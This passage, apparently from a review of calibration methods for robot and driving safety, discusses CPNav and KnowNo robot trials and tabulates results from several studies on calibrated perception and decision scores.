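Chen and colleagues report that calibration improved the success rate of CPNav's physical robot by 24.9% in relative terms, and a measure that also rewards short paths by 15.2%. But with or without calibration, the robot chose only among moves already checked for collisions, so the test shows at most that calibration helped it search.

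Calibration reduced how often KnowNo's physical robots asked for help, but Ren and colleagues measured completed tasks and not injuries or damage.

None of these physical tests compared a robot that used separate perception and decision scores with one that used a single combined score. The table counts test cases and excludes calibration examples.

| Study | What it calibrated | Setting | Trials | Safety measure | Result |
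|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues | Object labels and plan compliance | Real driving scenes, plans judged as text | 50 scenes | Compliance with driving rules | 0.933 without the perception filter, 0.959 with it |
| Bhatt and colleagues, UNCAP | Confidence in detected objects | Simulated connected cars | 4 scenarios | Driving score, including violations | 52.4% without fusion, 78.8% with it |
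| Marques and colleagues | Prediction that a path is safe or unsafe | Simulated driving, no intervention | 15,321 frames | Unsafe paths flagged | 89.6%, with alarms on 51.8% of safe paths |
| Darabi and colleagues | Distance to the goal, in the conformal baseline only | Simulated navigation, scored afterwards | 300 tasks per score for GPT-4o | Ranking of runs by risk of failure | Conformal baseline worse than random order |
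| Lee and Har | Alarm threshold | Physical arm, scored afterwards | 50 runs | Chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one | 86%, against 95% for a simpler detector |
| Farooq and colleagues | Nothing | Recorded mobile robots | 86 unsafe events | Warnings in time to act | At most 22% of events |
| Chen and colleagues, CPNav | Choice of movement | Physical robot in two apartments | 24 searches per method | None; object found | 20 with calibration, 16 without |
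| Ren and colleagues, KnowNo | Choice of action | Physical sorting arm | 50 runs per method | None; task completed | 74% with calibration, 72% without, with less help |
| Dixit and colleagues, PwC | Boxes around obstacles | Physical four-legged robot | 30 layouts | Safe runs and collisions | Safe in 90% of runs; the version calibrated on average error hit a chair in half |
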